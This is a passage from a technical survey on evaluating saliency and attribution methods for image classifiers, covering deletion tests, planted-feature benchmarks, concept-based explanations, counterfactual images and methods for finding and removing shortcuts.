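Some aspects cannot be deleted pixel by pixel. Suppose a classifier outputs the average brightness of an image of 100 pixels, all with brightness 0.6. After k pixels turn black, in any order, the output is 0.6 × (1 − k/100). The correct map gives every pixel the same relevance, but any other map, even a random one, has the same area under the curve, 0.3. In a photograph with light and dark parts, blacking out the light parts first lowers the average fastest. The test then gives a better score to a map that highlights the light parts, although the classifier treats all positions alike. And if a network recognises night scenes by their darkness,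 blacking out pixels adds evidence for that class and may raise its score.

Deletion tests cannot remove what is already missing from an image, so even if a saliency map could show an encoded absence, such as the missing green pixel, it would not score higher for doing so.

### Black squares that look like health

The removal step also produces pictures unlike those the network was trained on. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan in which a vision transformer correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the network's prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still fully visible. In a deletion test, those patches would count as important evidence for the tumour.

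The errors were systematic. Masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy", and it still did so when the researchers avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. The name for this is missingness bias, and the usual measure compares how often the network predicts each class with and without random masking:

$$\mathrm{Bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb E_{x'}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

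Here x is an intact image, x′ is a masked one, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. If a network classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 80 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the proportions stay the same, the bias is zero.

Masking a patch hides its pixels, but it also makes the picture darker on average and adds straight edges, and a network can respond to either change. The test therefore alters whole-picture properties that it cannot measure, and the effect is attributed to the pixels under the mask.

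Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes little computation and adjusts the network's class scores z to Wz + b without changing the network itself. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's original prediction for the intact one, ideally with a separate correction for each amount of masking. In medical images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the network on masked inputs. On brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP found with MCal also better preserved the network's confidence when shown alone.

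There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the measure covers only class proportions, so a network that guessed at random, but in the right proportions, whenever an image contained a black square would score as unbiased. Second, some of the random masks must cover the tumour. For those scans, the correction is intended to restore the answer "tumour" after the evidence has gone, which is an odd goal for a tool meant to measure the effect of removing evidence. MCal may well make deletion tests of patches fairer, but it does not extend them to brightness, contrast or absent features, because the tests still remove or restore only patches.

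Another remedy, which Hooker and colleagues suggested in 2019, is to retrain the network after deleting the pixels, so that the masks are no longer unfamiliar. The deleted pixels are judged important if the new network has low accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample in which the original network used only feature x₁, but another feature x₂ predicts the label just as well. After x₁ is deleted, a new network can switch to x₂ and reach the same accuracy, so a map that correctly highlighted x₁ would fail the test.

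Insertion tests can produce strange rankings too. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept a growing fraction of each chest X-ray, chosen according to the map, and recorded the network's prediction score. A random mask had an area under the score curve of 0.683. Guided Integrated Gradients (0.735) and plain Integrated Gradients (0.711) beat it, but five other methods did worse, including Grad-CAM at 0.594. A possible reason is that scattered pixels preserve an X-ray's layout and overall brightness better than one compact blob does. The paper recommends caution with this test because its ranking disagreed with the researchers' visual impression of the maps. That may be the right advice, but judging maps by eye is an informal annotation test and has the problems described above.

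### Planting a feature and randomising the labels

To check whether a map is right, it helps to know for certain what the network used. Planting a watermark in the training images does not guarantee that the network uses it, since the network may rely on the original content instead. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, which used images of birds in front of a sky and dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The correct map was supposed to highlight only the background, but a network trained on those images was also accurate when it saw only the animal.

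To solve this, they first weaken the link between the original images and their labels. In a task with two classes, *label reassignment* keeps each image's label with probability r and flips it otherwise. No classifier using only the original images can then have an expected accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, and nothing in the original photographs helps to predict them. The researchers then alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to the positive class only. A network that reaches 95 percent accuracy on 200 test images must have used the alteration, because the chance of doing this by luck is practically zero.

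The next step defines where the correct map should be bright. The *effective region* of an alteration is the set of pixels that it changes:

$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

where q(m_l, x) is the image x after alteration m_l. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could ignore the bottom completely and answer "negative" whenever the top is bare. Relevance at the top of a negative image would then be correct, though nothing is there. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the *joint* effective region, the union over all the alterations, and measure the share of relevance inside it:

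$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

Here s_i is the relevance of pixel i, F is the region and D is the number of pixels. For a nearly perfect network at r = 0.5, the share should be close to 100 percent.

Researchers collected 1,200 photographs for each of several bird species and trained 100 networks on pairs of species that are easy to confuse, with the labels fully randomised. For each network, they altered images in one of five ways: a blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, added noise or a watermark. About 70 percent of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy. The researchers compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on those networks.

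No method consistently placed close to 100 percent of the relevance inside the region. SHAP was the best, averaging 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the picture, where a random map would have scored 40 percent. An average pixel inside the region therefore had about 3.3 times as much relevance as one outside. SHAP's performance depended strongly on the kind of alteration. Methods often detected a watermark better in images that had it than in images where its absence was the clue.

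Three further experiments varied one condition at a time:

- As a network's accuracy rose during training, the share of relevance in the region should have risen too. It did so consistently only for SHAP with a watermark.
- More visible alterations did not reliably attract more relevance, again except for SHAP with a watermark. This exception is inconvenient, because an auditor most needs help with the faint ones.
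- When the original labels were partly preserved, the network could also use the bird. Shapley values computed from the accuracy then require a share of at least 1.5 − r for the altered region, so 70 percent at r = 0.8. With the watermark, SHAP's share declined as r rose, and the gradient also followed the expected range on marked images. With the other alterations there was no such trend, even for SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

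Requiring 100 percent is probably too strict for some alterations. A network may have to compare one part of a photograph with the rest to notice that it is too bright. The surroundings then act as a suppressor, like the blank wall that showed the lighting, and relevance outside the region would correctly describe the computation. A network can recognise a watermark without such a comparison, which may partly explain why the maps did better with it.

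### What the effective region leaves out

Blur, brightness, hue and noise are data aspects that pixel maps struggle to express, and this test checks only whether a map shows where they are. Two networks, one trained on a hue shift in the left half of the picture and the other on a blur in the same half, have the same effective region, and a map that fills this region gets a perfect score for both. Someone who looks at either map still can't tell whether colour or sharpness decided the label.

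The measure also becomes less informative as the region grows. If the alteration changes every pixel, as a darker exposure would, the effective region is the whole picture and every possible map scores 100 percent. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by requiring alterations to be local. The requirement is sensible for a measure of overlap, but it excludes properties of the picture as a whole. The measure handles absence better than most tests do, because the joint region gives credit for relevance at the empty spot. But this works only when the missing thing has a fixed place, unlike a missing spaniel, which could have been anywhere in the picture.

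Other planted-feature tests differ mainly in how they guarantee the right answer:

- BAM, which Yang and Kim introduced in 2019, pastes objects into scenes and compares networks that learned to name the objects with networks that learned to name the scenes. Zhou and colleagues object that a scene network may ignore an object even where it is correlated with the label.
- SMERF, by Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), uses artificial images and controls how complicated the network's reasoning is. This brings in features that matter only in combination, which most other tests omit.
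- *AttributionLab* (2023) sets the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data, so there is no doubt about what training produced.
- Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange several pictures in a grid. In their strictest version the class score has no connection to the other cells, so any relevance there is certainly an error.

The last two tests have the most reliable ground truth. But the grid test checks only whether the relevance is in the right cell, and the other three check only whether it is on the right object or pixels. A method would score no higher on any of them for reporting that the object's colour, rather than its shape, was decisive.

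Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real network. Developers would train other networks that are certain to use a known feature, then check that their method highlights it. This is good advice when developers suspect a watermark, but as in the 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, someone first has to think of the feature.

### A detector that recognised the file format

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) accidentally found a shortcut that has no location in the image. They trained detectors of AI-generated images on 169,751 real photographs from online product reviews and 16,776 synthetic ones from ten image generators. Shops approve refunds based on such photographs, and a moderator who rejects one must be able to justify the decision, so the researchers wanted to know whether a saliency map could serve as evidence.

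Their best detector relied on the file format for its near-perfect score. The real photographs were stored as WebP files and the synthetic ones as JPEG files. The detector's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.9999, where a perfect detector would get 1 and guessing on these data would get about 0.09. When the researchers converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the area fell to 0.7254. The areas for five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 in the same test, so the conversion had not simply removed the signs that the images were synthetic.

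Kuturin and colleagues first tried to fix the problem by converting the synthetic training images to WebP and retraining the detector, but this made the problem harder to see. The area under the curve was 0.9976 on converted test images, yet when synthetic files were left in their original form, the detector gave them a typical probability of being fake of 0.0004 and caught only a quarter of them. The real photographs still carried traces of an earlier compression, and the synthetic ones now carried traces of the researchers' conversion. The detector worked reasonably well on original files only when both classes had gone through an identical final conversion, with an area of 0.892 compared with 0.680. Even then, its classification of a third of the images changed under at least one of eight ways of compressing them.

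A compression trace covers the whole frame, so a test that removes one region at a time could hardly have revealed it. The researchers discovered it by converting the files, which changed the trace itself, and running the detector again.

### Maps against a random map

Kuturin and colleagues then tested the maps by blurring regions in order of relevance and measuring the AOPC. They accepted a map only if it did better than three simple controls made without using the detector: a random map, a blob in the centre of the picture, and an edge map. For the comparison with the random map, the whole 95 percent interval had to lie above zero.

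The results depended on the detector. The detector from the first repair classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real, and no map was measurably better than the random map on it. On the improved detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map for edited photographs and 8 of 17 did for fully synthetic ones. The 17 include the centre and edge controls, which never beat it. If a detector labels every image real, removing a region hardly changes its output, so there is very little for a map to explain. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of attribution methods is a property of the detector. The second run also used 200 edited photographs instead of 100, which makes a difference from the random map easier to detect, but the larger sample alone is unlikely to explain a change from none to 12.

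These are some of the results for the improved detector on edited photographs. Pixel precision measures how well the map ranks pixels inside the edited region above the others, and the last column is the share of photographs in which the map's peak fell inside that region:

| Map | AOPC advantage over random | Pixel precision | Peak inside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.170 | 0.075 |
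| Centre blob | 0.037 (not significant) | 0.462 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | 0.015 (not significant) | 0.380 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (not significant) | 0.183 | 0.205 |

The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps of connected areas. It is level with a blob in the middle of the picture in pixel precision, and the edge map scores highest in the last column. Neither control contains any information about the detector. They score well because people tend to edit objects near the centre, and objects have edges. Occlusion, which ranked near the top in the deletion test, is far below the centre blob in pixel precision.

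The edited regions were also an imperfect reference. In the typical photograph edited with one of the three tools, more than a third of the changed area was outside the region the tool was supposed to edit. For the other two tools, the typical share was about 1 percent or less.

Comparing maps with a random one is a good safeguard against overrating them, and few earlier tests in this area were as strict. But this comparison can fail a correct map when the evidence is spread out. Suppose a detector relies only on a compression trace that is equally strong everywhere. Blurring one region would lower its score as much as blurring any other region of the same size. The correct map would be uniform, so it could not beat the random map and would fail the test. The test could also pass an incorrect map, because blurring leaves its own processing trace, and a detector sensitive to such traces might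 react more to the blur than to the loss of what was there.

The choice of replacement affects the result. On the detector from the first repair, switching from blur to the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for the whole family of region-based methods. The researchers did not repeat this check on the improved detector, so its 12 successes have been shown only for blur.

### Which method, by which test

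Different tests rank attribution methods differently, so testing doesn't settle which method to believe when their maps disagree. Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods by agreement with radiologists, yet it did worse than a random mask in the insertion test on chest X-rays, and Kuturin and colleagues found no advantage for any related method. Differences in the networks and images account for some of this. But in the table above, the networks and images are the same for every row, and the order of the methods still changes from column to column.

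Combining several scores into a single ranking would not reveal an aspect that every score misses. For example, if a network relies on a photograph's exposure, overlap measures have no region to compare with the saliency map. Adding a deletion score would not solve this, because removing pixels also changes the exposure.

Unlike tests that measure overlap with a region, the Explainer Divergence Score of Cardozo and colleagues compares maps with other maps. It worked for noise over the whole picture, and the same procedure could be used for file compression, overall brightness or a missing object. However, a person might still be unable to see in the maps what the detector finds there.

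## Explanations that name or display the feature

Software may be able to detect from a set of relevance maps that a network relies on the brightness of photographs, but an auditor also needs to learn that the property is brightness. Methods that go beyond a single map measure the network's response to a named property, generate an altered photograph with that property changed, or search thousands of maps for a pattern that a person can recognise.

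### Testing a concept that the user supplies

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from example pictures. Someone who wants to know whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes collects some pictures with stripes and some without. The test then has four steps:

1. The network processes both sets of pictures, and the software records the activations a in one layer.
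2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept activation vector v, which points in the direction of "striped".
3. For each zebra photograph, the software calculates how the zebra score changes as the activations move in that direction.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the change is positive.

The quantity in the third step is the sensitivity,

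$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a}\cdot v$$

A concept doesn't need a location, so TCAV can test for properties of the whole picture. For example, dark and bright scenes can define a concept just as striped and plain objects can. TCAV can also reveal that a neuron responds to the absence of a feature. In the setter example, a neuron computed ReLU(s − 2p), where s detects setter fur and p detects spaniel snouts. For the setter photograph, (s, p) is (1, 0) and the neuron's gradient is (1, −2). The vector for "spaniel snout" is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is −2, even though the photograph contains no spaniel. Integrated Gradients gave the snout detector no share of the neuron's activation.

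The result depends on the example pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that the pictures with and without the concept should usually come from the same class. If most tagged X-rays show arthritis and most untagged ones show healthy knees, the vector for "tag" will point partly towards arthritis.

Noise in the activations can also turn the vector in the wrong direction, for the same reason that suppressors mislead relevance maps. Suppose two units in a layer record the object pixel and the wall pixel from the lighting example. A classifier that separates light objects from dark ones has weights (1, −1), because it subtracts the lighting. If the rest of the network simply outputs the wall unit, it responds only to the lighting, yet its sensitivity to "light object" is 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1.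 Delzer and Bender describe an alternative, the pattern concept activation vector:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, q]}{\sigma_q^2}$$

where q is 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the others, and σ_q² is the variance of q. In the example, this vector points along (1, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly zero.

TCAV can only test concepts that people supply. In the 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, it led reviewers to reject a faulty network, but the researchers had already warned them and defined the concept.

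### A separate map for each channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) looks for concepts in the network's own channels, the pattern detectors of a convolutional layer. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, built it on LRP. Like LRP, it hands the class score back layer by layer, but at a chosen layer it discards the relevance of every channel outside a chosen set θ:

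$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}\;\delta_{j\in\theta}\;R_j(x\mid\theta)$$

The factor δ is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen channels and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pixel on a bird's head gets a relevance of 0.4 through one channel and 0.3 through another. Ordinary LRP shows only the total, 0.7, while CRP produces a separate map for each channel, with 0.4 at that pixel in one map and 0.3 in the other. Adding up the relevance in a map gives that channel's contribution to the decision.

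The network's channels have numbers instead of names, so a companion method called Relevance Maximization uses example images to show what a channel detects. It searches a collection for the images in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, then displays only the parts that the channel's own map highlights. The older practice was to show the images that activate the channel most, but a channel can be very active without affecting the prediction.

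Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of the Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a red patch. An ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. CRP found one channel there whose example images were all red and another whose example images all showed black or brown eyes. The red channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail. But the dotted plumage on the body contributed most to the prediction, probably because many moderately relevant pixels add up over a large area. CRP therefore separates colour from texture, while a single map mixes them together.

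In another example, four channels all responded to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had almost none. For a picture of a laptop, the signs of the first three were nearly reversed. All four channels were active in similar places, so they would have looked interchangeable from their activations alone.

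Like LRP, CRP has difficulty showing how the absence of a feature affects a score. An inactive "spaniel snout" channel gets no relevance in the photograph of the setter, so showing its effect still requires a map of the setter score on a picture of a spaniel.

### Channels that respond to a watermark

Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to investigate a shortcut in a network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a safe, the ordinary map highlighted a horizontal band with a watermark. They looked up the channels most relevant inside the band. The images that activated these channels most suggested that the channels detect white strokes, but the images in which the channels were most relevant showed that the network used the strokes to detect written characters.

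They then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and recorded the network's confidence. The watermark had helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without these channels. They conclude that the network works correctly on safes without a watermark, but one photograph is not enough to establish this.

Searching in the opposite direction, for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant, was more informative. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers contained similar watermarks, many of them hard to see. An auditor who started with the safe could therefore discover a shortcut in classes that nobody had suspected. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are legitimate evidence, so removing it everywhere could harm the recognition of those classes.

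*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) points out that a channel can also look relevant by chance. The paper groups correlated channels into a tree and tests, from the top down, whether each group contains information about the label beyond the rest of the layer. This keeps the probability of any false finding below a fixed level α. With 512 channels and α = 0.05, a single channel needs a p-value below about 0.0001. The paper applies the test to DNA sequences, but the test can also use CRP scores. The test would still select a suppressor, because the wall pixel is informative once the object pixel is known.

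### People judging a black border

In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and had to say whether it had affected the prediction. With CRP and its example images, they were right 89.1 percent of the time when the border had mattered and 72.6 percent when it had not. Grad-CAM came second, with 74.9 and 52.6 percent. Integrated Gradients came last, with 53.7 and 49.7 percent, about the same as guessing.

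The black border may have put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. If the researchers used the usual black baseline, the method gave every border pixel a relevance of zero, even when the classifier relied on the border.

Participants' confidence did not reflect their accuracy. They were about 77 percent confident with Integrated Gradients and 76 percent with CRP. They also rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, possibly because it gives them more to look at. Even with CRP, they blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

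The participants knew about the border beforehand, so the study shows that CRP helps people check a suspicion. Achtibat and colleagues leave unknown shortcuts to future work.

### Splitting channels that mix concepts

Channel 361 responds to watermarks, whiskers and webs, so no single name fits it. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a common version, which keeps only the k strongest features:

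$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Here x is the vector of activations, W_enc and b_pre are learned numbers, and z is the list of feature values, nearly all zero. A decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Training reduces the error of that approximation, and a second loss term promotes the use of features that would otherwise stay inactive. In the 2025 paper, each layer of the vision transformers has its own autoencoder, trained on ImageNet photographs.

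Suppose a layer has two units, and watermarks activate them as (1, 0), webs as (0, 1) and whiskers as (0.7, 0.7). The activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from whiskers or from a faint watermark and a faint web together. If the autoencoder can use only one feature, it has to represent them as whiskers. This works if pictures usually contain only a few of the concepts, but it could give the wrong answer for a picture that contains both a watermark and a web.

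*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that such features were meaningful in three kinds of vision model and helped to detect pictures unlike the training data. But a feature can be useful without corresponding to one visual concept. A stricter test would change one known property, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and check whether only the matching feature responds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes a gap in the benchmarks for such tests. Some synthetic benchmarks have known properties, and the SUB collection has realistic bird pictures with controlled substitutions, but its designers made it for a different type of model. Sparse autoencoders are therefore a promising but still weakly tested way to name what a vision network uses.

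### Changing one attribute at a time

A counterfactual image is a photograph altered to show what would change the model's decision. A heatmap that highlights a cheetah's eyes doesn't show whether their size, colour or shape mattered. A picture of the same animal with larger eyes, together with the classifier's new score, shows whether size mattered.

StylEx, the method that *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduces, produces such pictures with an image generator. An encoder E compresses a photograph x into a list of numbers, and the generator G uses that list and the classifier's output C(x) to draw a copy, x′. Training minimises

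$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal L_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

The first term rewards realistic pictures, the second keeps the generator's behaviour smooth, and the third makes the copy resemble the original. The last penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the copy and the original. Without it, the generator could leave out a barely visible detail that is decisive for the classifier.

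In the generator, many style coordinates control the picture. A search procedure called AttFind raises and lowers each coordinate in many pictures and measures the average effect on the target class's score. It selects the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the pictures that this coordinate explains, and repeats the search on the rest. People then look at the altered pictures and name each selected coordinate, such as "open mouth" or "pupil size".

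AttFind discards a coordinate if increasing it and decreasing it both raise the target score on average. This excludes attributes with inconsistent effects, but it could also exclude one that the network uses. If a network treats both very dark and very bright photographs as signs of a faulty camera, the procedure might drop brightness.

*Explaining in Style* tests the attributes in two ways. In one test, people saw two animations of an attribute and had to pick out a third animation of the same attribute from two options, so guessing would give 50 percent. The other test counted how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the classifier's decision on 1,000 random pictures:

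| Classifier | Correct answers by people | Decision flips with StylEx | Decision flips if the generator trains without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Species of wild cat | – | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Diabetic eye disease | – | 100% | 0% |

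Training with the classifier made little difference for faces, but it was essential for leaves and eyes, where the evidence is subtle. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes rarely flipped the classifier's decision, though changing 40 flipped it for 94 percent of the pictures.

In a further test, people described each attribute in one to four words. They all used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's most important attribute. The generator can add glasses to a face without them, so it can show the effect of a missing feature, which no map of the original face could highlight. It can also change several attributes together. In one picture of a sick leaf, each of three changes had a small effect on the score, but making all three changed the decision to "healthy".

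A generator can vary only what it has learned to draw. If none of its training pictures contains a hospital tag, it is unlikely to learn to add one. It also redraws every picture, so it might not reproduce the compression traces that identified the synthetic product photographs. If wrinkles and grey hair nearly always occur together in its training pictures, one coordinate might change both, leaving it unclear which of them the classifier used.

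### Counterfactual images in medicine

The eye disease in the table is diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the central retina. When trained without the classifier, the generator produced only healthy-looking retinal images, so it could not show any sign of the disease. *Explaining in Style* reports that with the classifier, the most important attributes matched known signs. But the test with people did not include retinal images, so this match depends on the researchers' own comparison. An attribute that matches a known sign is also easier to recognise than one nobody has described.

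Delzer and Bender tested a newer kind of counterfactual on two medical problems. Their method changes a picture step by step until the classifier's decision flips. To keep the picture plausible, it passes each change through a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. A smoothed copy of the classifier guides the changes, because the original's decision can flip in response to faint patterns that mean nothing to a person. To produce several explanations of one picture, the method blocks changes it has already used.

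A technique called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses the altered pictures to repair the classifier. A teacher, ideally a human expert, looks at each one and decides whether it belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the classifier was relying on a shortcut, so the technique adds that picture to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier.

One problem was to tell early ovarian follicles from growing ones in microscope images. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger, so a model can rely on size instead. The researchers measured accuracy separately for small and large follicles of each stage and took the average. The average rose from 72.5 to 83.9 percent, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 48.1 to 66.7 percent. Pixel maps and wavelet maps do not express size well, whereas a picture of the same follicle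 at a different size shows it immediately.

The other problem was detecting breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The method raised average accuracy from 55.3 to 78.7 percent when each hospital's images came almost entirely from one class. When only one of the four combinations of class and hospital was rare, average accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactual images and could not find the cause. Some differed in cell structure and others mainly in colour, but judging whether they were realistic requires expertise in tissue diagnosis, which may make counterfactual images in this field hard to interpret.

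### Sorting thousands of maps

A shortcut that affects 2 percent of the pictures is easy to miss when someone looks at maps one by one. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which comes from the same 2019 study as the horse watermark, groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups. It first calculates the similarity of every pair of maps h_i and h_j, for example as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

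where σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. These values form a network of links between maps. SpRAy uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the links to give each map a short list of coordinates, which places maps close together if chains of similar maps connect them. A clustering program, or a person looking at a plot, then divides them into groups.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all the remaining digits were white. The maps of the zeros formed two groups, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and another for those it recognised by shape. The analysis can separate these groups without anyone suspecting colour beforehand, but a person still has to look at the pictures in the first group and notice that they are all red.

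Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups maps mainly by position. A watermark that can appear in any of four corners would probably produce four groups instead of one. Applying SpRAy to the relevance of channels in a deeper layer can help with this, and with separating properties that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast. But people can't read those deeper maps directly, so they rely even more on the pictures in each group to work out what it means.

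Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy identifies pictures with a shortcut, using small collections in which some combinations of class and shortcut made up only 1 percent of the pictures. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. For faces with a watermark of varying strength, it assigned 30 pictures to a group that had 10 members, and only 20 percent of those pictures belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, it produced no usable groups.

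Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They already knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could repeat the result.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been discoveries. It grouped the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of some images from one hospital and, in the small sample, happened to appear in only one class. It grouped the faces by background colour. The researchers had not planned either shortcut, and a method for finding unsuspected shortcuts should detect such features. However, the researchers did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background.

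### Averaging relevance by segment

Segment Attribution Tables, the method that Hinns and Martens used to compare the relevance of watermarks and manes, avoid the problem of position by adding names. A second model outlines parts of each picture, such as "eyes" or "hooves". If A is the relevance map and M_i marks the pixels of segment i, the segment's score is

$$|\bar a_i| = \left|\frac{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}}\right|$$

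The software averages the relevance within a segment before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative relevance cancel out, unlike in Clark and colleagues' measure. This is useful if a network has learned to subtract a watermark. The software then averages the scores, or their ranks, over all the pictures.

Hinns and Martens tested how common a shortcut must be before the table shows it. They put watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures, trained networks to separate zebras from horses, and examined every network on the same test pictures, all of them watermarked. The watermark stood out clearly once about 15 percent of the training zebras had one. At 25 percent, its average rank among the 12 segments was about 2.3, while adding watermarks to the test pictures changed the accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. When every training zebra had a watermark, its rank was about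 1.5 and the accuracy changed by 50 points, because the network classified any watermarked picture as a zebra.

Every network was tested on the same pictures, so the rising rank must come from the networks rather than from how much a watermark stands out. This is better evidence than a single bright watermark would be. But the researchers had to include "watermark" in the list of segments, in place of "neck". For their other experiments, ChatGPT proposed the list and they edited it. An auditor with no reason to include watermarks would get a table of parts such as eyes, manes and hooves, with no entry for watermarks.

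The tables also have the same limits as the maps they summarise. A high score for "mane" could be due to its colour, texture or shape, and a missing object has no segment to score. Overall brightness is a property of the whole picture, so the whole picture would have to be one segment, and its average relevance wouldn't show that brightness was the reason.

### Finding a shortcut and fixing it

Delzer and Bender compared some of these methods by how well they help to remove a shortcut, a more demanding test than whether people like the explanations. They trained one network for each of nine small collections of pictures. Eight of these had 1,000 pictures for training and validation, with as few as eight training examples in the rarest group. Two of the repairs they compared were based on concept vectors. P-ClArC replaces each picture's value along the shortcut's vector with the average for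 pictures that lack the shortcut. RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to the vector during further training. Two methods that don't use explanations served as controls. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the most errors.

The table shows average accuracy over the groups, in percent, for five of the collections. Every method except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) received correct labels showing which pictures had the shortcut.

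| Task and shortcut | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital colour | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
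| Stage of a follicle; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine collections. The explanation-based methods usually did better than the controls, including on background brightness and hospital colour, which are hard to show on a map of locations. A concept vector can therefore capture such properties well enough to reduce a network's reliance on them, if someone has labelled the pictures.

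When the labels came from SpRAy instead, the repairs became less reliable. RR-ClArC's average fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent for the watermark, and from 79.8 to 68.8 percent for the follicles, which is worse than no repair. Wrong labels were part of the problem, but many validation sets also contained just two pictures from a rare group, so the researchers could not tell which settings had worked best. For the watermark, one of the rejected settings would have done nearly as well as the best result with correct labels.

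There are also reasons for caution about CFKD's lead. The comparison is not fully independent, because Bender is the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor with only biased pictures would not have. The controls were also at a disadvantage, because DFR had to reuse pictures the network had already learned, although its designers recommend new ones.

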